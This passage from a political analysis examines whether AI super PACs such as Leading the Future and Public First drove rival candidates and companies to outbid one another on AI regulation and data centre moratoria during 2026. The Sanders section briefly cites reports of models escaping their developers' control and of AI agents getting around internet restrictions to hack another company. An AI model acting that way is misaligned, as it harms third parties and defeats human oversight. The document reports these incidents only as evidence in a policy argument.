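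A group that threatens to spend against politicians has to deter far more of them than it can afford to attack. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against one candidate, Alex Bores. At that price, the $75 million it had raised by June 2026 would have paid for about nine such campaigns, while all 435 House seats were up for election. The threat therefore worked only if politicians did not know whom the group would attack next. A rival group could weaken it by promising to defend the targets.

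The Public First network in effect promised to protect politicians who took up AI policy. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded it, told NOTUS that he wanted them to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep."

### The networks and their donors

The table gives the main groups that spent on federal races, mostly as Gage describes them.

| Group | Who is behind it | What it wants |
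|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman | Light regulation, with one national law that overrides state laws |
| Public First | Anthropic (through a nonprofit); Dario Amodei; employees of AI companies | Binding rules for developers of the most advanced AI |
| Guardrails Alliance | Employees of AI companies; unions of teachers and professors | Safety rules, workers' rights and less political influence for AI money |
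| Tomorrow Together | Rob Flaherty, from Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy | A Democratic Party that stands up to the AI industry |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire | Support for candidates such as Bores |
| Alliance for a Better Future | A conservative group allied with Leading the Future | Republicans who favour AI development |

Leading the Future says it opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who support them. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. In April, according to Axios, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. This total is larger than the $75 million because it covers more groups. One of the network's super PACs, Think Big, spends on Democrats, and another, American Mission, spends on Republicans.

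Public First has the same structure. One of its super PACs, Jobs and Democracy, supports Democrats. Another, Defending Our Values, supports Republicans, and a third works with both parties. Carson founded the network with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. It began with a pledge of $50 million.

In February Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit, and complained that "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side. Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million, for a total of $40 million.

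That headline about candidates is misleading, because neither gift can be used for elections. The restriction may matter less in practice, though. If Public First Action would have spent other donors' money on public education, Anthropic's gift lets it spend that money on campaigns instead. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the nonprofit passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter. Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell whose money that was or what it would otherwise have paid for.

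Amodei's $1 million carries no such restriction. He gave it in May directly to a super PAC, which could use it to support or oppose candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million. OpenAI employees have therefore helped fund the opposition to a network that their company's president helped fund.

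Guardrails Alliance launched in June to counter Leading the Future. Its donors include John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together concentrate on defeating opponents, while Public First mostly rewards allies in both parties.

The industry also put money into other political groups. Innovation Council Action, which the White House adviser David Sacks supports, planned to score legislators on how far they backed President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support. Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California, and joined Google to fund one for California's legislative races.

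### The fight over Alex Bores

Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former engineer at the data company Palantir, entered the race for the 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district has more than six times as many Democrats as Republicans, so the Democratic primary would effectively decide the seat. On 17 November, Leading the Future made Bores its first target because he had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Bores replied that opponents who feared regulation by someone who understood their business were "telling on themselves", Common Dreams reported.

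An early advertisement warned that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". By 19 February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million against Bores. Public First's Democratic arm then entered the race with $450,000 in his support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

A tracker run by Transformer lists four payments by Think Big against Bores between 11 and 27 March, totaling about $470,000. Jobs and Democracy then made three payments supporting him between 3 and 6 April, totaling about $261,000. This pattern fits a spending race, but campaigns also spend more as voting approaches. By the day before the primary, groups linked to the two companies had spent more than $15 million.

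Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores finished a few thousand votes behind. Most observers had expected Lasher to win. He had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, for whom he had once worked. In his victory speech, Lasher said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

Published totals for the race differ mainly because they include different groups. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* separates Public First from its allies, while Campbell and Wuthmann's (2026) *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* counts every outside group.

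| Count | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Sledge | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First only |
| Politico | About $26 million | $8 million against Bores and more than $18 million for him, about $12 million of it from Public First |
| Rogelberg | $27 million | $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him from all groups favouring strict rules |
| Campbell and Wuthmann | More than $39 million | All outside spending, including Bloomberg's money for Lasher |

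Part of the gap between the two-network count and the larger ones comes from You Can Push Back, which had spent nearly $2 million on Bores by the eve of the vote. Estimates for Public First also differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts its share at about $15 million, $3 million more than Politico does. In every count that separates the two sides, Bores's supporters heavily outspent Leading the Future.

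### Whether the attack helped its target

Advocates of regulation argue that Leading the Future made Bores a stronger candidate. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies, said on the first day that the attack would strengthen his reputation as a champion of AI safety. After the primary, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, another group that favours regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. The day before the primary, Michigan Public also judged that the heavy advertising had mainly raised his profile.

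Calvin's comparison leaves out spending by groups supporting Bores, which was more than twice Leading the Future's. Ordinary positive advertising could therefore explain much of his rise. Polls taken between mid-November and mid-February would be the most useful, because the attacks had begun but Public First had not yet entered the race. If Bores was already rising in the polls then, the attacks themselves probably helped him.

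Much of the money for Bores arrived because Leading the Future had targeted him, so the attack may also have helped him indirectly, even if the hostile advertisements lost him votes.

Leading the Future gained little in policy from defeating Bores. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not "crazy to argue" that the network should have backed Bores.

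In its election-night statement, the network did not mention Bores and said that Leading the Future supported national rules with "strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with the network's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on the same scale. Carson called the loss a "tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because safety advocates had shown how much money they could raise. He also claimed that pressure from Public First had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future.

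Kovacevich dismissed this as spin: "You only need to spin when you don't succeed." He has a point about the result, since Public First wanted to elect a well-known advocate of regulation and did not. But Carson's claim about fundraising has some support. On 30 June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the donations to a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation. Anthropic had given nothing more by then, so the new money came from other donors.

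Later spending also suggests that the fight made large public attacks less attractive. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but Sledge calculated in late October that contested general-election races had received only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending. The super PACs may have pulled back because the Bores strategy was defeated, but public anger about data centres and jobs could explain the retreat equally well, and the campaign-finance observers Sledge interviewed stressed that anger.

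### The results in November

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by 6 November, according to figures Gage took from Transformer's tracker that day. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour stricter rules spent $44.4 million. Earlier in the year, the same tracker showed that the groups favouring light regulation had spent more.

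| Spending up to | For light regulation | For stricter regulation |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 April | $8.15 million | $3.56 million |
| 26 June | $22 million | Nearly $28 million |
| 6 November | $27.9 million | $44.4 million |

In early April, groups favouring light regulation had outspent their opponents by more than two to one. By November, their opponents had outspent them by about 1.6 to 1, even though Leading the Future still had more than $20 million in the bank. The figures for groups favouring stricter regulation include the populist groups as well as Public First. White's separate tracker counts $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The groups' final reports were not due until December.

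By the morning after the election, Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). They also gained more than 40 House seats. The table lists the results that Gage names for each group, except for Leading the Future's many winners in safe seats.

| Group | Democrats it supported | Republicans it supported |
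|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Won: Jared Moskowitz (Florida) | Lost: Darline Graham (South Carolina, Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina) |
| Public First | Won: Manny Rutinel (Colorado), Brian Poindexter (Ohio), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania), Scott Wiener (California) | Won: Pete Ricketts (Nebraska, Senate). Lost: Carlos De La Cruz (Texas), Rhett Marques (Alabama), Scott Singer (Florida), Alex Mealer (Texas) |
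| Alliance for a Better Future | None named | Lost: Susan Collins (Maine), Mike Rogers (Michigan), Ashley Hinson (Iowa), all Senate |

All five Democrats won, and ten of the eleven Republicans lost. A candidate's party predicts these results far better than the donors' views on AI do. Public First supported candidates of both parties on the same issue, yet its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost.

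Gage writes that Leading the Future lost every competitive general-election race it entered, meaning Graham's, Flint's and Buckhout's. But Leading the Future also backed Moskowitz, who beat Singer, the candidate Public First supported. Whether that counts as a competitive win depends on how close one thinks the race was.

Leading the Future spent more supporting Graham than it spent on any other general-election candidate. Its super PACs spent $4.8 million on her according to press reports, or $3.2 million according to the federal records available by 6 November. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". The nickname may have hurt Graham in a year when voters rejected data centres in nearly all local ballot measures, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas and Texas, so her loss may have had other causes.

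AI probably decided few congressional races. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not seem to determine how people voted outside some local contests. In a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited in June, AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The exit poll in which 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor suggests greater importance, but voters can call an issue a major factor without ranking it above the cost of living or changing their vote because of it.

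### Why win rates mislead

A group that supports candidates who were going to win anyway can win almost every race it enters without influencing any of them. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and measures its effect for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that claimed a success rate of about 92 per cent.

| Fairshake's races in 2026, by White's count | Won | Entered | Success rate |
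|---|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 | 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 | 18 | 56% |
| Both together | 84 | 92 | 91% |

The win rate in competitive races is the informative one, but even that doesn't reflect how much was spent on each race. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to the losing side. Brown, the senator the crypto industry had helped defeat in 2024, won his race to return to the Senate even though the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

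White's tracker defines a race as competitive if independent forecasters rate it as a toss-up or as leaning to one party. Its *Election results* section puts money spent supporting favourites in safer seats in a separate category. This distinction matters as much for assessing Leading the Future as for Fairshake, because Leading the Future spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

Supporting a candidate who is likely to win can still be a sensible use of money. The winner will be in office to vote on AI and may remember who helped. A donor who wants access to legislators may even prefer likely winners to less certain candidates. But if a group mostly backs likely winners, a high win rate measures how well it predicts elections and doesn't measure whether voters agree with it.

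Win rates can mislead in the same way when a group spends against candidates. All six of Tomorrow Together's targets and all five of Guardrails Alliance's lost, giving the populist groups a record of 11 out of 11. But both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the record covers ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in an election that Democrats won heavily.

Suppose the groups' money had no effect, the results were independent, and each of the nine Republicans had a 95 per cent chance of losing in such a year. All nine would then lose 63 per cent of the time (0.95⁹). If each had a 50 per cent chance of losing, all nine would lose only about once in 500 such elections. The record would therefore be impressive in an ordinary year, but it is weak evidence that the money had an effect when one party is winning almost everywhere.

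The Democratic wave readily explains every target's defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California. His race alone is not enough to measure the groups' influence, because he may have had other weaknesses. A better test would compare targeted Republicans with similar Republicans in races the groups ignored, looking at how both performed relative to forecasts.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it had supported also lost. Leading the Future said it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". Guardrails Alliance said its goal was to make AI money "politically toxic". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

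### Higher spending and higher promises

The spending race is easy to document because the groups said which rivals they were responding to and federal filings date their payments. Kovacevich thinks it began with Anthropic's support for state AI laws, which he says provoked the creation of Leading the Future. Public First and Guardrails Alliance were then formed in response to that network. Each new organisation gave donors on the other side a reason to contribute.

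None of this shows that candidates promised more. Bores, for example, had sponsored the RAISE Act before any super PAC took an interest in him, so his support for regulation cannot have been a response to the money. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that AI-linked super PACs had spent more than $2.8 million supporting at least seven congressional candidates in Texas by April. The super PACs may have chosen those candidates because of what they already believed, or because they looked likely to win.

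The most plausible case of a real bidding contest involved Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida. Leading the Future funded a committee supporting him, and Public First ran advertisements for him that praised his apparent opposition to federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Donalds then had something to gain from both networks, and by August he had announced a federal bill to regulate data centres. But he was also competing for voters who disliked data centres, so the bill alone does not show that either network's money changed his position.

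OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, so a legislator who softens or hardens a bill may be responding to lobbyists rather than to the fear of a political attack.

The donors' own demands did change. In February, Anthropic asked mainly for transparency from AI developers, controls on chip exports, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July, it thought transparency was not enough and wanted governments to be able to block the release of dangerous models. It called its plan "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date", a comparison consistent with outbidding. But Anthropic cited new evidence as its reason. Its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system.

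OpenAI moved in the same direction. By late June it supported stronger state safety measures and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, while its president's money was still funding the campaign against supporters of regulation. OpenAI accepted more rules as the spending grew, but it should have hardened its opposition to them if the two companies had been outbidding each other for opposite audiences.

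## Competition between candidates of the same party

Outbidding should be strongest within a party, because candidates for its nomination compete for nearly the same voters. The 2028 presidential nomination contests are a good place to look for it. Both are open because the Constitution bars Trump from a third term, and possible candidates had begun to position themselves on AI well before the 2026 midterms.

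### More talk about technology

Democrats who might run talked about technology more as 2026 went on. Researchers at Upswing studied 21 of them for Reset Tech, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology regulation. They collected nearly 30,000 posts on X from 38 accounts and 3,868 press releases from 16 officeholders, all dated between 1 January and 15 October. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. Only jobs and the economy came up more often in the releases.

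A candidate can mention AI four times as often while asking for the same things they asked for in January. The figures also cover technology in general. Mentions in the releases clustered around data centres and phone bans in schools, and phone bans have little to do with the risks of AI. The published results also leave out Democrats who aren't thinking of running for president. If their mentions of technology rose just as fast, presidential ambition would explain none of the increase.

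### What the Democratic contenders asked for

In August, Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates about Senator Bernie Sanders's recent call for the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, then the most far-reaching demand from a prominent politician on the left. None embraced the idea, according to *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). About half did not reply, including Kamala Harris, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and the former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg. Only Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, answered directly, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?"

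On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites an X user's count of at least 22 elected politicians who replied within about a day by calling for legislation. All but three were Democrats, and they included Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois and Senators Mark Kelly, Chris Murphy and Chris Van Hollen, who are all possible candidates.

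The table ranks five contenders' demands roughly from the mildest to the most far-reaching.

| Contender | Demand | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rahm Emanuel | Faster permits for energy projects, with technology companies paying for upgrades | August |
| Gavin Newsom | Transparency rules and independent audits of AI models, in two bills he signed | 9 September |
| Pete Buttigieg | Federal regulation like that of nuclear power or aviation | 13 September |
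| Ro Khanna, congressman from California | A federal agency, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models | 9 September |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, congresswoman from New York | A halt to new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards | 25 March |

The candidates' demands did not grow over time, as we would expect if they had been outbidding one another. The most far-reaching demand came first, and nobody who spoke in September went beyond it. This ranking is debatable, because a halt to construction and a licence for AI models are different remedies. But the September proposals did not escalate either, since Buttigieg spoke four days after Khanna and asked for something less specific.

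Coxon's resignation explains the burst of statements more simply than rivalry does, because it gave everyone a reason to speak at the same time. Beeton introduces Newsom's announcement with the words "Not to be outdone", but a governor can sign only bills that the legislature has already passed. Newsom may have chosen the day with his rivals in mind, but he can't have devised the two bills in response to them.

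Some contenders reversed their positions on data centres. By August, Pritzker had revoked Illinois's tax breaks for data centres, and Governor Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania was attacking "irresponsible" projects. Otterbein and Thompson call both moves stark reversals, but they also describe voters turning sharply against data centres over the previous year. That shift would have been reason enough for both governors to change course, even without pressure from each other.

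### Sanders raises his demands

On the left, Sanders himself escalated most clearly. In January he was already proposing a moratorium on data centres, and on 25 March he and Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a nationwide one. On 10 August he asked the companies to pause AI development. After the midterms he told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called for legislation to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, as Giella (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*.

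The March bill already linked data centres to fears of an AI catastrophe. A draft of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop construction until Congress enacts a law that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and its first finding refers to warnings of catastrophe. The House version, which Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, covers the expansion of existing data centres as well as new ones. When the two announced the proposal, the Associated Press considered it unlikely to advance in either chamber, so its sponsors were unlikely to have to make it work.

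That makes large demands easy to make, but it doesn't show that a rival prompted them. Sanders cited new evidence as his reason for each later step. His August letter pointed to models that had escaped their developers' control and viruses that researchers had designed with AI. *Pause AI Development NOW* (Sanders 2026), published in September, relies mainly on an incident in which OpenAI's agents got around restrictions on internet access and hacked into another company's computers.

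No prominent Democrat was taking a stronger position on AI than Sanders, who sits in the Senate as an independent. In March, NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production* quoted him complaining that Democratic leaders did not take AI seriously enough and calling it "literally an existential threat." His stated fear was as strong in March as in December, and only the remedy he proposed became stronger. He may have timed the August letter for the election, but the incidents he cited explain its content better than competition with colleagues who were mostly avoiding the subject.

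### Why many Democrats held back

Democratic leaders were slow to take up an issue on which most voters agreed with them. In January, Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a party undecided whether to attack the technology industry or present itself as friendly to innovation. Eleven advocacy groups had written to House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries, urging a break with Trump's deregulation and complaining that the heads of a new Democratic commission on AI were too close to the industry. Consultants and advocates told Axios that some Democrats might fear losing more of Silicon Valley's support.

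The five Democratic pollsters and strategists interviewed in Winsor (2026), *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, also blamed big money, along with timid leadership and the party's economic instincts. They were inferring other people's motives and had a stake in the argument. One of them, Alyssa Cass, had advised Alex Bores in the primary where AI super PACs spent millions on both sides.

If fear of donors did hold Democrats back, it limited outbidding in a way that the theory of ethnic parties leaves out. Ethnic parties mainly have to please one group of voters. American candidates also need money, and some donors would punish them for a demand that primary voters might reward.

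Democrats also had reasons for caution that did not involve donors. A House staffer told Axios that condemning data centres carried "equal political risk", because the party could look as one-sided as the Republicans. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed a statewide moratorium out of concern for jobs, because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed.

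### Republicans between Trump and their voters

Republican candidates can compete for President Trump's approval by promising fewer rules on AI, or for the support of safety-minded voters by promising more. Trump has embraced the AI industry, while most Republican voters put safety ahead of innovation. In a Politico survey of more than 2,000 adults, reported in Wilkins (2026), *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified*, 55 per cent of Republicans and 66 per cent of Democrats said that if they were developing AI and saw signs that it could destroy humanity, they would stop, even though other laboratories might continue.

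Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has sided with the voters. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) quotes his warning that a few companies are assembling power "without precedent in the American experience". Winsor reports that Hawley's language has sharpened and that Democratic strategists worry he could outflank their party. Mills and Curi write that Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has been among the most vocal Republicans on state regulation, which puts him at odds with Trump's order against state AI laws. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, makes the populist case from outside government, so he won't have to carry out the policies he demands.

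Vice President JD Vance's position on AI regulation has barely changed. In a speech in Paris in February 2025, he warned European leaders against burdensome regulation. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said the request felt like a "Trojan horse", as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Where the candidates stand on AI*. Vance suspects that large companies want rules that would shut out smaller competitors. Like Hawley, he appeals to distrust of big technology firms, but he draws the opposite conclusion about regulation.

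These Republicans disagree with one another, but there is little sign that any of them raised a demand because another had done so. DeSantis, as a governor, has his own reason to defend states' power to legislate. Vance's position has not changed. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worried in August that Vance might become the first major candidate other than Ocasio-Cortez to support a data centre moratorium, but Stokel-Walker's December account describes no such change.

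Trump's hold on the Republican Party probably discourages its candidates from outbidding each other. Candidates of either party who demand more than their rivals risk losing some donors, but Republicans also risk a public attack from the president, who still influences primary voters. This deterrent may weaken as his term nears its end.

### New York's moratorium

The best-documented case of pressure within one party is in New York. On 4 June 2026 the state legislature passed a data center moratorium sponsored by Kristen Gonzalez, the Democratic senator who had earlier argued for a three-year pause. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. On 14 July she instead issued an executive order that was narrower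 than the bill, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

| | Legislature's bill | Hochul's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size of data centre covered | More than 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts or more |
| Length of pause | One year | Until the state completes an environmental study, which Hochul expected to take about a year |
| Other measures | New electricity and water rates; public hearings; a third of energy from renewable sources | Guidance for towns negotiating with developers; a possible fund for the electricity grid |

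The order pauses state environmental permits. It does not affect local permits, applications the state had already judged complete, or data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. The immediate effect may be modest, since the largest data centres had mostly gone to other states. But by May developers had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centres to New York's grid, including more than 8 gigawatts requested in 2025.

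Hochul's office said that the bill was complicated and that an order was the fastest way to act. She was also running for re-election while voters worried about electricity costs. Her Republican opponent, Bruce Blakeman, opposed a statewide moratorium as too broad, so any competitive pressure to go further came from her own party.

Hochul and Gonzalez each moved towards a position the other could accept, which looks more like bargaining than outbidding. Gonzalez had already shortened her proposed pause from three years to one in a bill that needed a majority. Hochul acted about six weeks after the legislature did, which would fit outbidding, but she offered less than the legislature had. Gonzalez then stood beside Hochul at the signing ceremony. Gonzalez later campaigned to extend the pause, returning to her original demand.

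Other states did less than New York. By 1 July, lawmakers in 15 states were considering data center bans, but none had taken effect (Hughes 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*).

### Candidates for governor and the Senate

Midterm candidates were quicker to promise a pause than the presidential contenders, and many of them were running against someone from the other party. In Texas, Democrat Gina Hinojosa called on Governor Greg Abbott, her Republican opponent, to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, cites a 22 July report for this demand.

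Abbott then moved towards Hinojosa's position. *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, mentions a Texas moratorium dated 3 August, pending a state audit. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Abbott told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data centre permits. These may have been two separate steps, but both came after Hinojosa's demand, and she still won. Ceylon's governing party also lost in 1956 after adopting its challenger's language policy.

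The order of events in Texas fits outbidding better than anything in the presidential field does, even though the Texas rivals belonged to different parties. But public opinion can also explain it. In a national exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. With a majority that large, the median voter is an opponent, so the competition is centripetal: candidates who move towards a moratorium are moving towards the centre of opinion, even if the policy sounds drastic.

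It would also explain why some Republicans running in general elections broke with Trump's approach. Mike Rogers, the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, supported a one-year moratorium, and Stacy Garrity, its nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a pause. Rogers lost to Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who favoured a local moratorium and federal regulation.

William Lawrence, a progressive Democratic nominee for a House seat in mid-Michigan, may have influenced other candidates more directly. Weigel (2026), in *The year tech started losing*, writes that Lawrence set the tone for them by campaigning against data centres. Imitation could be the first stage of a bidding contest, but Weigel does not report that anyone tried to go further than Lawrence.

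### The local ballot measures

In November, residents voted on 41 local measures concerning data centres, and 40 of the results went against the industry. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an additional review of industrial projects, including data centres. Stanciuc counts ten states with such measures, while Ruddock counts thirteen. Giella later counted 47 measures, with 46 results against the industry. The differences may be due to definitions or late results, but the industry won only once in every count.

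The measures varied in severity. Voters in Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into the city's charter, while other places changed their zoning rules or challenged a decision to rezone land. In Ohio, which held 21 of the 41 votes, ten cities and villages amended their charters with help from Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group. Several Ohio measures passed with more than 70 per cent of the vote, so they must have attracted many supporters of both parties.

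The results somewhat overstate national opposition, because towns are most likely to hold such votes where people have already organised against a project. They are more useful as evidence of the risk politicians take by backing one. In Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 people where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, residents removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed it. Officials elsewhere who hear about Piqua have a reason to oppose the next project, whether or not a rival has raised the issue.

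### Bills, water and AI risk

Whether any of this counts as bidding over AI risk depends on why people object to data centres. Brookings argues that the buildings have become a proxy for AI because they are its most visible part, and it connects the protests with fears about jobs. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many as in the whole of 2025. But the growth of the protests does not show why people are protesting, and Brookings supports its argument mainly with other commentators' interpretations.

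Reports on the November votes stress more immediate concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and the economic effects of AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. In Texas, an organiser told Ruddock that rural people resented tax breaks for data centres while their schools were closing.

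The proposals themselves offer another clue, because each one specifies what would end the halt.

| Proposal | What would end the halt |
|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's federal bill | A federal law on the economic, environmental and safety effects of AI |
| Hochul's order in New York | A state study of effects on the grid, water, air and host communities |
| Hinojosa's plan for Texas | State laws on water, electricity, air and property rights |

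Only the federal bill makes construction depend on the safety of AI. A data centre with its own power supply and little need for water would address most of the concerns behind the two state measures, even if it trained a dangerous model. A governor who extended one of those pauses would be outbidding rivals on the issues of electricity and water, and would not need any view about extinction or loss of control.

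Voters may still worry about both AI itself and the local effects of data centres. Giella cites a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and many of them must also oppose data centres. A survey experiment could separate the two motives. Researchers would describe the same building to all participants, including its noise and its demand for power and water, but tell half of them that it will train AI and the other half that it will store bank records. Any difference in opposition between the two groups would measure how much of the opposition concerns AI itself.

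## Whether outbidding changes policy

Politicians, companies and campaigners made many large demands about AI between 2024 and 2026, but few became law unchanged. If outbidding affects policy, laws should be stricter, weaker or passed later than they would have been with only ordinary bargaining, lobbying and new evidence about AI. Four disputes can help test this: the attempts to override state AI laws, California's two AI safety bills, New York's RAISE Act, and the White House's order on reviewing advanced models.

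### How to judge a case

For each dispute, researchers can record what people first asked for, what the government enacted and who changed position in between. They can then look for the best explanation that doesn't involve outbidding, such as lobbying, an accident or a new model's abilities.

The gap between the first demand and the final law is, by itself, weak evidence of whether outbidding changed the law. Most bills lose something in negotiation, and sponsors who expect this may ask for more than they want. A better test compares the final law with the one that would have passed if nobody had exaggerated to beat a rival. Nobody can observe that law, so any conclusion depends on the order of events and the reasons people gave.

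Exaggeration in these disputes takes two forms. Over-promising means telling people that AI will bring abundance, cures or victory over China if the government adopts the right policy. Over-opposing means rejecting every compromise on the grounds that any rule would stop innovation or that only a ban is enough.

A 1978 model by the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal helps explain how a large demand can either strengthen a law or prevent one. Suppose laws run from 0 (no rules) to 10 (the strictest), and a governor who prefers 3 can only sign or veto what the legislature sends. The governor will sign anything below 6, because a law at 6 is as far from 3 as having no law. Sponsors who ask for 5 therefore get a stricter law than the governor wanted, but sponsors who ask for 8 get nothing. If opponents persuade the governor that rules are costly, and the governor's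 preference falls to 2, the limit falls to 4 and the bill at 5 fails too.

### Overriding state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's version of 5 June kept the ten-year term but tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. States that enforced their AI laws would have risked losing federal funds. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reports that the ban was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, and that the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it.

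Opponents of the ban on state AI laws included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some state laws. She then abandoned the deal, warning that it could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, sponsored the amendment that removed the ban. Another Democrat, Ed Markey, said Congress would not "sell out our kids and local communities", according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

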